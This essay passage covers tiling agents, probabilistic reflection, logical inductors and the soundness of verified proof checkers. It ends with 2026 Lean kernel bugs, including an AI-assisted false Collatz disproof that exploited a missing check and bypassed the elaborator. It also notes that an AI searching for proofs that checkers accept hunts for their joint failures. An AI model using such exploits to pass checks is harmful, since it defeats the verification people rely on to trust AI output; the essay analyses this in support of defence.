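At ten steps a second, a robot takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Even if the risk of error is one in a billion at each step, the chance that it has made no error falls to 37 percent after a billion steps, or a little over three years. If a robot runs indefinitely, the risk per step must therefore shrink over time to keep the total risk low. If the risk is 1 in 2,000 at the first step and halves at each step after that, the total never exceeds 1 in 1,000.

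Errors with a common cause don't add up in this way. If a million proofs rest on one theory, the only risk is that the theory has a false axiom. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky preferred proofs to tests for this reason.

That reason holds only while the agent keeps using the same axioms. Every sensor report is a new premise, with its own chance of being false. The proof checker must also accept only valid proofs, and the hardware must run it correctly. Yudkowsky limited the argument to certain kinds of self-modification inside a computer chip, where the environment is highly deterministic. For the cold-store robot, this means n should count new premises instead of inferences. If the robot starts with true beliefs, stores a thousand sensor reports that each have a one-in-a-million chance of error, and soundly draws a billion conclusions from them, the chance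 of any false belief is still at most 0.1 percent.

### Likely beliefs, unlikely pools

Requiring every belief in the pool to be at least 99 percent likely is a weaker invariant than requiring every belief to be true, and Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* of 1961 shows why it is a poor substitute. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets, each equally likely to be the single winner. An agent that accepts anything at least 99 percent likely will accept "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on, since each of these is 99.9 percent likely. Exactly one of these beliefs must be false. If the agent joins all thousand with "and", it concludes that no ticket will win, although it also believes that one will.

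The bound n × e is exact here. Only one ticket can win, so no two of the thousand beliefs can be false together. The chance that at least one is false is therefore the sum of their separate chances, 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

Kyburg responded by giving up the rule that an agent may always join two accepted beliefs with "and". But modus ponens also uses two premises. If A and "if A then B" are each 99 percent likely, B may be only 98 percent likely. In general, the chance that a soundly derived conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that its premises are false. Sound rules with one premise preserve the 99 percent standard, but most useful reasoning combines several premises.

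David Makinson described the related *preface paradox* in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the mistakes that surely remain. If the book makes 500 independent statements and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.7 percent. The author can reasonably believe each statement and also believe that at least one is false, but these beliefs can't all be true. The author can't delete the false statements without knowing which ones they are.

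An agent can avoid both paradoxes by storing probabilities instead of accepting sentences. It then gives each ticket a 99.9 percent chance of losing and "every ticket will lose" a zero percent chance, and these probabilities are consistent. But the designer then needs a standard other than whether every belief is true. A robot that gives "the front door is open" a 99 percent chance when the door is shut has been unlucky or misinformed, but its probability isn't false in the way a sentence can be.

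### Conclusions that new information overturns

If a set of premises entails a conclusion, adding more premises doesn't change that. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's induction depended on it, because it let the robot keep adding sensor reports without withdrawing anything it had already derived.

Probabilistic conclusions don't have this property. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the front door is open because the switch has just reported it, and then learns that an electrician is testing the switch. Its confidence should fall, even though it made no mistake earlier and every sentence it relied on is still true.

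This happens in mathematics too. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses an argument for the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability roughly 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, and if the pairs are also treated as independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1.

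The same argument gives the same answer for primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The argument gave a probability of 1 to something false because it allowed for chance but not for an overlooked connection. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimate by only about 30 percent, but without a proof no one can rule out another connection that changes it completely. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an estimation method that considers a whole set of arguments and revises its answer as new ones arrive, unlike a proof, which settles a question by itself. They don't expect every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

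### The adviser and the coin

Section 7 of "Tiling Agents" gives an example in which this matters to a builder. An action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Its average payoff is $30, though the paper prints $25. An adviser that can see the coin proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. A builder that can't see the coin calculates the average, accepts every proposal, and gets $10 each time.

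Suppose the builder could have had $20 by declining. The calculation of $30 was correct for an action chosen without looking at the coin, but the proposal was evidence that the coin had landed tails. A builder who insisted on a proof would have been safe, because no one can prove from what the builder knows that the action pays more than $20. A valid proof is equally good whoever suggests it, so the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model could take suggestions from an untrusted component. A commenter in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concludes that separating suggestion from verification in this way doesn't work for agents that maximise expected value.

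The builder can correct the calculation by asking what the action is worth *given that the adviser proposed it*, which depends on the chance h that the adviser is hostile. Suppose that a hostile adviser proposes the action only on tails and a friendly one only on heads. Both kinds make a proposal half the time, so a proposal doesn't reveal which kind the builder has. The proposed action is worth 10h + 50(1 − h) dollars, which is more than $20 only if h is below 75 percent. The builder now relies on an estimate of h instead of the proof, and that estimate may be wrong.

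### A system that knows its own probabilities

To judge a successor like itself in this way, the builder needs to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", about a language that can express such claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's undefinability theorem in its announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

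Let T be a consistent theory, and let P give each sentence a probability. P must be *coherent*, which means that the possible structures can be given weights, adding up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. P must also give probability 1 to everything T proves. The language then gets a symbol for P, so that it can contain sentences like "P('φ') is above 0.5".

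We would like the system to know its own probabilities exactly. For any fractions a and b, it would be certain that P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if P(φ) does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') is below 1". Every possible value of P(G) then leads to a contradiction. If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain of that, and so certain of G, which makes P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G, and so certain that P(G) is below 1, which means P(G) is below 1.

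Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P('φ') < b") = 1

This is their *reflection principle*. Both inequalities are strict, so the system can approximate each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but doesn't always have the exact value. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's account of the result, illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" (W for short).

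- If P(W) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that. It would therefore be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that W is true, and P(W) would be 1.
- So P(W) is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that the figure lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but gives only a 30 percent chance to its being below 0.3.

To prove that a suitable P exists, they considered, for each candidate P, the set of all coherent distributions that describe P correctly in this sense. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, which means it describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute this P, and Yudkowsky added that they hadn't yet worked out whether it would get a self-modifying agent past the Löbian obstacle.

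The system also obeys the principle but can't fully rely on it. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle. Again, the system can have every instance but can't be certain of the general claim.

The reflection principle guarantees that the system's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate, but not that its beliefs about the environment are true. If T includes the axiom that the cold store's light is on whenever the front door is open, P assigns that axiom probability 1 even after the bulb has burnt out.

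This gap between certainty and truth makes it easier to avoid Montague's contradiction, which affected Ahrenbach's logics. The contradiction came from assuming both that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes two well-known theories of truth that each give up one of the corresponding assumptions about truth. A theory of probability can naturally keep the assumption about theorems and drop the other, since a sentence can have probability 1 without being true.

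Accurate self-knowledge doesn't ensure good choices either. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed a test in which G is equivalent to "P('G') is below 0.1". Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays 5. By the argument for W, P(G) is 0.1, so A should be worth 9. But the reader described probabilities that seem to meet every requirement, in which the agent is certain to choose B and thinks G would probably be true if it chose A. The agent therefore values A at less than 5 and chooses B, and because it never tries A, it never discovers its mistake.

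### Logical inductors

The 2013 system had no method of computing its probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published one in full in 2016 and summarised it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Their reasoner sets prices each day on sentences of mathematics. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

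A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs reasonably fast on a computer can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard using any theorem prover.

Such a reasoner learns to believe theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a fast program produces one theorem a day, but the theorem prover needs years to confirm each one. Over time, the price of each new theorem on the day it appears still approaches $1. If these prices stayed well below $1, a trader could keep buying shares and collecting when the proofs arrived.

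The method also handles sentences like W. The price of "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents as the days pass. If the theorem prover's theory is consistent, the reasoner comes to expect the theory to stay consistent for any length of time a program can specify.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the full paper by the same five researchers, includes a theorem that the reasoner's current estimate of a quantity roughly equals what it expects its later estimate to be. This condition isn't enough for self-trust, because an agent could satisfy it and still expect its later beliefs to be wrong. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that it will later find out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. It expects its later probability to be 0.5 on average, which matches its current one.

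For real trust, one might want this instead:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p

If the agent learned that it would later be more than 90 percent confident of φ, it would become at least about 90 percent confident now. This principle resembles the soundness schema, with "I will be confident of φ" in place of "I can prove φ". But the principle fails for the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below p." If the agent learns that its later probability will be above p, it knows the sentence is false and should give the sentence a probability near 0.

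Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the test. They replace "above p" with a score that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. Let the truth value of φ be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it isn't. Their self-trust theorem is that, for each day's sentence in a series that a program can list quickly,

the expected value of (truth value of φ × score) is at least p × the expected score,

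apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. The later probability of the troublesome sentence settles so close to p that its score is nearly 0, so the sentence no longer breaks the rule.

The theorem covers what the reasoner expects of its later beliefs, and those beliefs can be false on any given day. The nearest thing to a guarantee of truth applies only in the limit. A sentence's price approaches $1 only if the theorem prover's theory proves it, so if that theory is sound, everything the reasoner is certain of in the limit is true. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they give little help to a designer who needs to know about the near future.

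### Trusting a successor to choose well

An agent that can't show that its successor's beliefs will be true might still be able to show that it has no reason to change the successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents may be the same machine at different times. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove a positive result about trust.

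Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so the updateless agent pays on heads even though it knows it will get nothing back.

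In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete *policy*, a list of what to do after each possible observation. Here Demski and colleagues need only assume that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it pretends to solder and then behaves just as the rewired robot would have. The two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they find this result unsatisfying because the agent fixes every choice in advance with a single calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust.

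The other version chooses one action at a time. It can fail to coordinate with itself, and an agent like that would want to modify itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds.

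Demski and colleagues first ruled such cases out by assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable" because the agent then trusts itself only by supposing that its decisions are good. Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes one later choice and can't lead to further self-modification.
- Fixing a later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to fix it and then making the same choice anyway.
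- The agent expects that picking the best later action, whatever it turns out to be, will be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination of actions.
- The agent is certain that its later choices will follow its present decision rule, though it need not know what they will be.

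Under these assumptions, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself now to fix a later choice. The modification is worth no more than leaving the choice open and then taking the best possible action, and the agent expects its later self to take that action or do equally well.

These theorems are quite different from the central trust lemma. Their probabilities are the agent's own and need not match the facts. An agent that is almost certain the compressor is off, when it is actually running, can trust a successor that makes the same mistake. If only outward behaviour affects value, a successor with false beliefs is as good as one with true beliefs that acts the same way. But the central trust lemma would be useful even for a successor that only reported its beliefs.

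Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and point out two weaknesses in the main one. First, the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which needs something like the 2013 reflection principle, and no one can compute that system's probabilities. Second, the assumption about the best later action is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

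They hope to deal with both problems by building on logical inductors, but this raises others. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. A logical inductor also prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence listing all those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices. The agent therefore has no probability for the claim that it will hold a particular set of beliefs tomorrow, which it would need to plan for that case. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's new prices count as an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would give a more realistic theorem.

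## 2015 to 2026: machine-checked soundness proofs for working proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that reads formal proofs and keeps a list of the theorems it has accepted. The list is a belief pool, and each command the program carries out is a time step. A checker has no sensors, and its theorems are about mathematical objects that never change. Its designer can therefore ignore jammed switches and doors that shut, but the rest of the induction still applies.

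Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, divide the designer's job into three claims:

- The logic is sound.
- The checker's source code follows the logic.
- The software that runs the source code runs it correctly.

The logicians of the 1930s dealt with the first claim. The other two concern whether a program implements a rule correctly. Modus ponens preserves truth, but a program meant to apply it might compare two formulas incorrectly and accept a step that isn't modus ponens.

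John Harrison began work on the second claim in 2006 with HOL Light, a prover for *higher-order logic* (HOL), in which one can make general statements about properties and functions as well as objects. Only HOL Light's kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml code, is supposed to be able to create theorems. Harrison modelled most of the kernel in HOL and proved the model sound. By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison used HOL with an extra axiom to prove ordinary HOL consistent, and used ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of HOL with one axiom removed.

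Harrison's model did not include the part of the kernel that adds definitions. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that the proof also did not cover OCaml itself, and that nobody had verified the translation from the OCaml code into HOL.

### Milawa's commands

Milawa is a theorem prover that Davis designed to verify its own extensions. Its logic describes natural numbers, symbols and pairs built from them, along with recursive functions on these objects. The kernel keeps a list of axioms, a list of accepted theorems and the name of the function it currently uses to check proofs. Four commands can change these.

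| Command | What it changes | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| verify | Adds a theorem | A proof that the current checker accepts |
| def | Adds a recursive function, with its definition as a new axiom | A proof that the function always finishes |
| witness | Adds a function that picks an object with a given property, if there is one, and a matching axiom | A well-formed property and an unused name |
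| switch | Replaces the checker | An accepted theorem about the new checker |

Davis and Myreen proved that every command preserves an invariant. Its full statement takes a few hundred lines, but these are the main parts:

- Every sentence on the two lists follows from the logic's rules and the current definitions.
- Every function that the user has defined has a meaning that fits its definition.
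- The current checker accepts a proof only if its conclusion follows by the rules from sentences on the lists.
- Each function in the logic matches the program of the same name that the computer runs.

A separate theorem states that when the definitions fit, anything that follows by the rules is true. So every theorem Milawa accepts is true.

The "verify" command preserves the invariant because the current checker accepts only what follows by the rules. The "def" command is more dangerous because it adds an axiom without proof. If a user could define f by f(x) = 1 + f(x), the new axiom would contradict Milawa's theorem that nothing equals itself plus 1. The required proof that the function always finishes rules out such definitions. Davis and Myreen show that this proof guarantees a result for every input, and they take those results as the function's meaning. The function's name must also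 be new, because redefining an old name would change the meaning of sentences already on the list and might make them false.

Milawa's induction rule was the hardest to prove sound. It uses ordinals up to ε₀, the first ordinal larger than every finite tower of ω's, and its soundness proof needs the fact that no sequence of these ordinals decreases forever. The proof of Goodstein's theorem uses the same fact. Kaufmann and Slind had already proved it in HOL4, another prover for higher-order logic, which Davis and Myreen used for their work.

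### Replacing the checker

Milawa's original checker requires proofs to include every elementary step, which makes them enormous. Davis and Myreen give the example of a proof that Milawa evaluates expressions correctly. Their attempts to write it out for the original checker failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its version of the proof, and the eleventh took less than three minutes.

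Each new checker accepts larger steps. The second adds 26 rules, including one that turns "A or B" into "B or A" in a single step. The eleventh accepts whole sequences of automated proof methods as one step.

Before Milawa will switch to a new checker, it must have accepted a theorem called the *fidelity claim*:

for every sentence A, if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then there is a proof of A that the original checker accepts

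The fidelity claim has the form □ₙₑw A → □ₒₗd A. Unlike the soundness schema, □A → A, it doesn't involve the truth of A, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems don't prevent Milawa from proving it. The chain of checkers therefore doesn't need ever weaker theories, unlike the chain of agents from P₃ down to P₀. The new checker can't prove any theorem that the old one couldn't, although its proofs may be much shorter.

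In Milawa, the first checker verifies the second, the second verifies the third, and so on, according to the project page. The second checker's fidelity proof alone involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes.

After Milawa switches to a new checker, its kernel adds A to its list whenever that checker accepts a proof of A. Like Weaver's machine when it acts on "S proves A", Milawa doesn't have to infer A, and the kernel never needs the general statement that everything it proves is true.

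However, consistency alone would not make switching safe. For example, adding to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent gives a consistent theory, because Peano arithmetic can't refute that axiom. But this theory proves that a proof of 0=1 exists, and therefore that a proof of every sentence exists. It would then prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. After switching to that checker, a prover based on this theory would accept 0=1.

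Milawa can't rule out within its own logic that a fidelity claim it has proved is false. Davis and Myreen proved in HOL4 that Milawa's theorems are true, which does rule this out. So if Milawa has proved a fidelity claim, the original checker could have proved whatever the new one accepts.

The fidelity claim is about the new checker as the logic defines it, but the kernel then runs a compiled program. The last part of the invariant connects the definition to the program. It has to allow for witness functions, which pick an object without giving a method for finding it. A program that tries to run one stops with an error.

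### From the logic to machine code

Software that runs ordinary programming languages is often far more complicated than a checker's kernel. Davis and Myreen therefore wrote a small runtime, called Jitawa, for Milawa's programming language, Lisp. Their proofs cover these layers:

| Layer | What they proved | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers 2 to 11 | They accept only what the original checker could prove | Milawa |
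| The logic | Its rules and definitions lead only to truths | HOL4 |
| The kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp | It follows the logic | HOL4 |
| Jitawa, 8,200 lines of machine code | It runs Lisp programs correctly on a model of an x86 processor | HOL4 |
| A small C and assembly program, the operating system and the physical processor | Nothing | Assumed to work |

The combined theorem states that, whatever the input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. The error message is necessary because Milawa's logic has no largest number, but Jitawa can store only numbers below 2³⁰. When a calculation produces a number too large to store, Jitawa stops before it can give a wrong answer.

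A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem. To show that Milawa does more than that, Davis and Myreen ran it through all its checker replacements. The run took five days and finished without an error.

They found no soundness bugs while proving the theorem, but found two smaller mistakes in a kernel that many careful people had already read. One allowed malformed definitions to become axioms, though they could see no way to derive a falsehood from it.

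Davis and Myreen list several remaining doubts. HOL4 or the computer that ran it could have a fault that let a bad proof through. The model of the processor might be inaccurate, or a real processor might not behave as designed. The operating system might fail to protect Milawa's memory or to deliver its input correctly. The formal definition of truth might also differ from what Davis and Myreen intended. A machine can check that their theorem follows from their definitions, but people have to judge whether the definitions are right.

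### Proving HOL sound in HOL

HOL4 could prove Milawa sound without an extra axiom because HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic. To prove HOL itself sound, HOL4 needs an extra assumption. In "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar assume that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite size so great that ordinary set theory can't prove any set has that size. HOL4 can then construct a structure in which all the theorems of ordinary HOL are true.

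So if ordinary HOL proves A, then A is true in the structure. Concluding A itself in HOL4 also requires a proof that A means the same thing inside the structure as outside it. Fallenstein and Kumar's software generates this proof for each sentence A that a user supplies. This gives the soundness schema for ordinary HOL, proved one sentence at a time in a stronger theory.

This proof would not cover a successor that also assumed the large cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added an infinite series of large cardinals and used it to build *model polymorphism*, an HOL counterpart of the method that trusts successors for κ more steps. They intended it for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

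Meanwhile, other work aimed at a sound version of the whole HOL Light program. HOL Light stores each theorem as a special kind of object that only the kernel's rules should be able to create. This restriction is the premise that beliefs enter the pool only by inference. HOL Light is written in OCaml, whose type system is supposed to enforce the restriction by preventing programs from forging theorems, but *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes a feature called "object magic" that can defeat the type system.

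The same article describes a second loophole that affects theorems already on the list. OCaml allowed programs to change the characters in a stored string, so someone could prove one theorem and then edit it to state another. The original inference was sound, and the theorem was true when the kernel accepted it. The induction fails in the case for sentences already in the pool, as it did when the driver pulled the cold-store door shut.

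In *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, Myreen, Owens and Kumar reported verified versions of each kernel function. They still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and show that the rest of the program could not bypass the kernel. In *Candle* (2022), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues completed this work with a verified clone of HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, and excludes both OCaml loopholes.

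The main theorem in CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* is that every fact the prover's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. *Candle* (2025), an extended version of the paper, gives the same guarantee.

Abrahamsson and colleagues did this work in HOL4, which uses the same logic as Candle. The soundness proof they built on explicitly assumes that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret HOL. HOL4 can't prove that one exists. Someone who doubts this assumption can still use the rest of the proof, which shows that Candle accepts only what follows from HOL's rules.

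### Lean4Lean

Lean, the language that the self-modifying proof agents used, has a more complicated logic than HOL and a kernel written in C++. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a second complete checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. The new checker is 20 to 50 percent slower than the original but can still check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Since Lean can prove things about Lean programs, it can be used to verify the new checker.

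In 2024 Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards that. In the later published version, he proves parts of the kernel correct and reports that the work has exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) announced a talk on verifying large parts of the checker and on open problems about Lean's rules.

"Correct" here means that the program follows a formal description of Lean's rules. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this is a statement about which proofs exist, so Lean may be able to prove it without extra axioms. But Lean can't prove that its rules are consistent without an extra axiom. Carneiro's 2019 thesis, "The Type Theory of Lean", proves their consistency from set theory with large cardinals.

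*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that the verification has not yet covered *inductive types*, which are data types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a user might define a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is "nested" because its definition refers to lists of trees.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In May 2026, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach described a system in which AI provers write proofs about cryptographic software. They argued that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. This argument is the usual reason for letting an unreliable program search for proofs, but it depends on the kernel being sound.

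On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, that Lean accepted. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

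According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, when a type is nested, the kernel replaces the nested part with a simpler type and checks that instead. Some types have a *phantom parameter*, a slot that the user must fill but that the type's data never use. The bug was that the simpler type left out whatever was in this slot, so the kernel never checked it. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* checks for this mistake by filling the slot with a malformed expression that treats a value of one type as though it had another.

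The program violated the premise that each of its inferences follows a sound rule, because it left out a check that Lean's rules required. The postmortem therefore calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Normal Lean code could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage of the software would have rejected the bad expression. Kumar's proof bypassed that stage by using Lean's tools for writing programs that construct code, which let it send the definition directly to the kernel.

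Lean4Lean had the same bug, because its code for inductive types was translated from the original kernel's and hadn't been verified yet. A complete proof of Lean4Lean's correctness would have ruled the bug out, since no one could have proved that a checker without the missing check follows the rules. Candle can't check Lean's proofs, but it avoids the problem because HOL's kernel has no rule for inductive types and derives them from simpler rules.

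A separately written checker, nanoda, did include the missing check, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

Two checkers are much safer than one if their errors are independent, and fooling both here took two different bugs. But an AI that searches for a proof both will accept is looking for cases where they fail together, so the low error rate on proofs written in good faith is weak evidence of how often such a search will succeed.

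### More bugs in Lean

The Collatz bug was one of several. Three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check certain definitions for variables that nothing had introduced. A malicious program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Two premises had therefore failed, because the inference rule lacked a check and sentences could enter the pool without any inference. A verified kernel would have supplied the missing check, but sentences could still have entered the pool without inference.

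As a defence, Lean's developers recommend Comparator, a tool that keeps the program that produced a proof away from the process that checks it. Comparator protected users from Hulin's bug, but the developers warned that the Collatz bug could get past it.

In August, Lean listed further kernel fixes. Counting Hulin's and Kumar's, the list describes five definite soundness problems, two of which affected users of Comparator. One of the problems was that a user could choose a name that clashed with one the kernel generates for the types it constructs internally. This violates the premise that each symbol keeps one meaning. A finished proof of the kernel's correctness would have excluded this bug too, because it would have to show that such clashes can't happen.

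Other bugs were outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company's researchers found while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6. They exploited a fault in a string-splitting function to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel's soundness was not at issue. The bug instead violated the assumption that a sentence can appear among the accepted theorems only by sound inference. A soundness proof that ruled out this bug would have had to cover the surrounding software as well as the kernel, as Candle's does.

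*Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports a bug in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. If a program tried to read the largest possible number of bytes from a file, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The file's data could then overwrite other parts of memory. Five lines of Lean code or a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug.

This bug threatens the premise that nothing corrupts the agent's memory. A verified kernel would not have protected against it, because the kernel would have run on the same faulty runtime. Verifying the runtime would help, but the proof must also cover the code that reads input. Jitawa reads each line with an ordinary C function, and its proof assumes, without proving it, that this function returns the right characters and does not change the rest of memory.

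### Processors that miscalculate

Even a correct program can produce a false theorem on a faulty processor, and some processor cores give wrong answers without warning. "Silent Data Corruptions at Scale" (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, describes one such core, which they found while investigating why files had gone missing from a database. It computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it handled many similar calculations correctly. In the database, this kind of error had made files that contained data appear empty.

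A proof checker also depends on comparisons and arithmetic, although none of these calculations involved one. If a core wrongly computes that two formulas match, the checker may accept an invalid step. The premise about memory and rules fails again, because the hardware is no longer carrying out the rule that the designer proved sound. Milawa's and Candle's theorems would not exclude this, because they cover only a processor that follows its specification.

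Running the check again on the same core may not expose an error. In "Cores That Don't Count" (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google estimated that a few cores in every several thousand machines were faulty in this way. One of them made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and the matching mistake when decrypting it. Data encrypted and decrypted on that core came back intact, so a test there would have found nothing wrong. When another machine decrypted the data, the result was gibberish.
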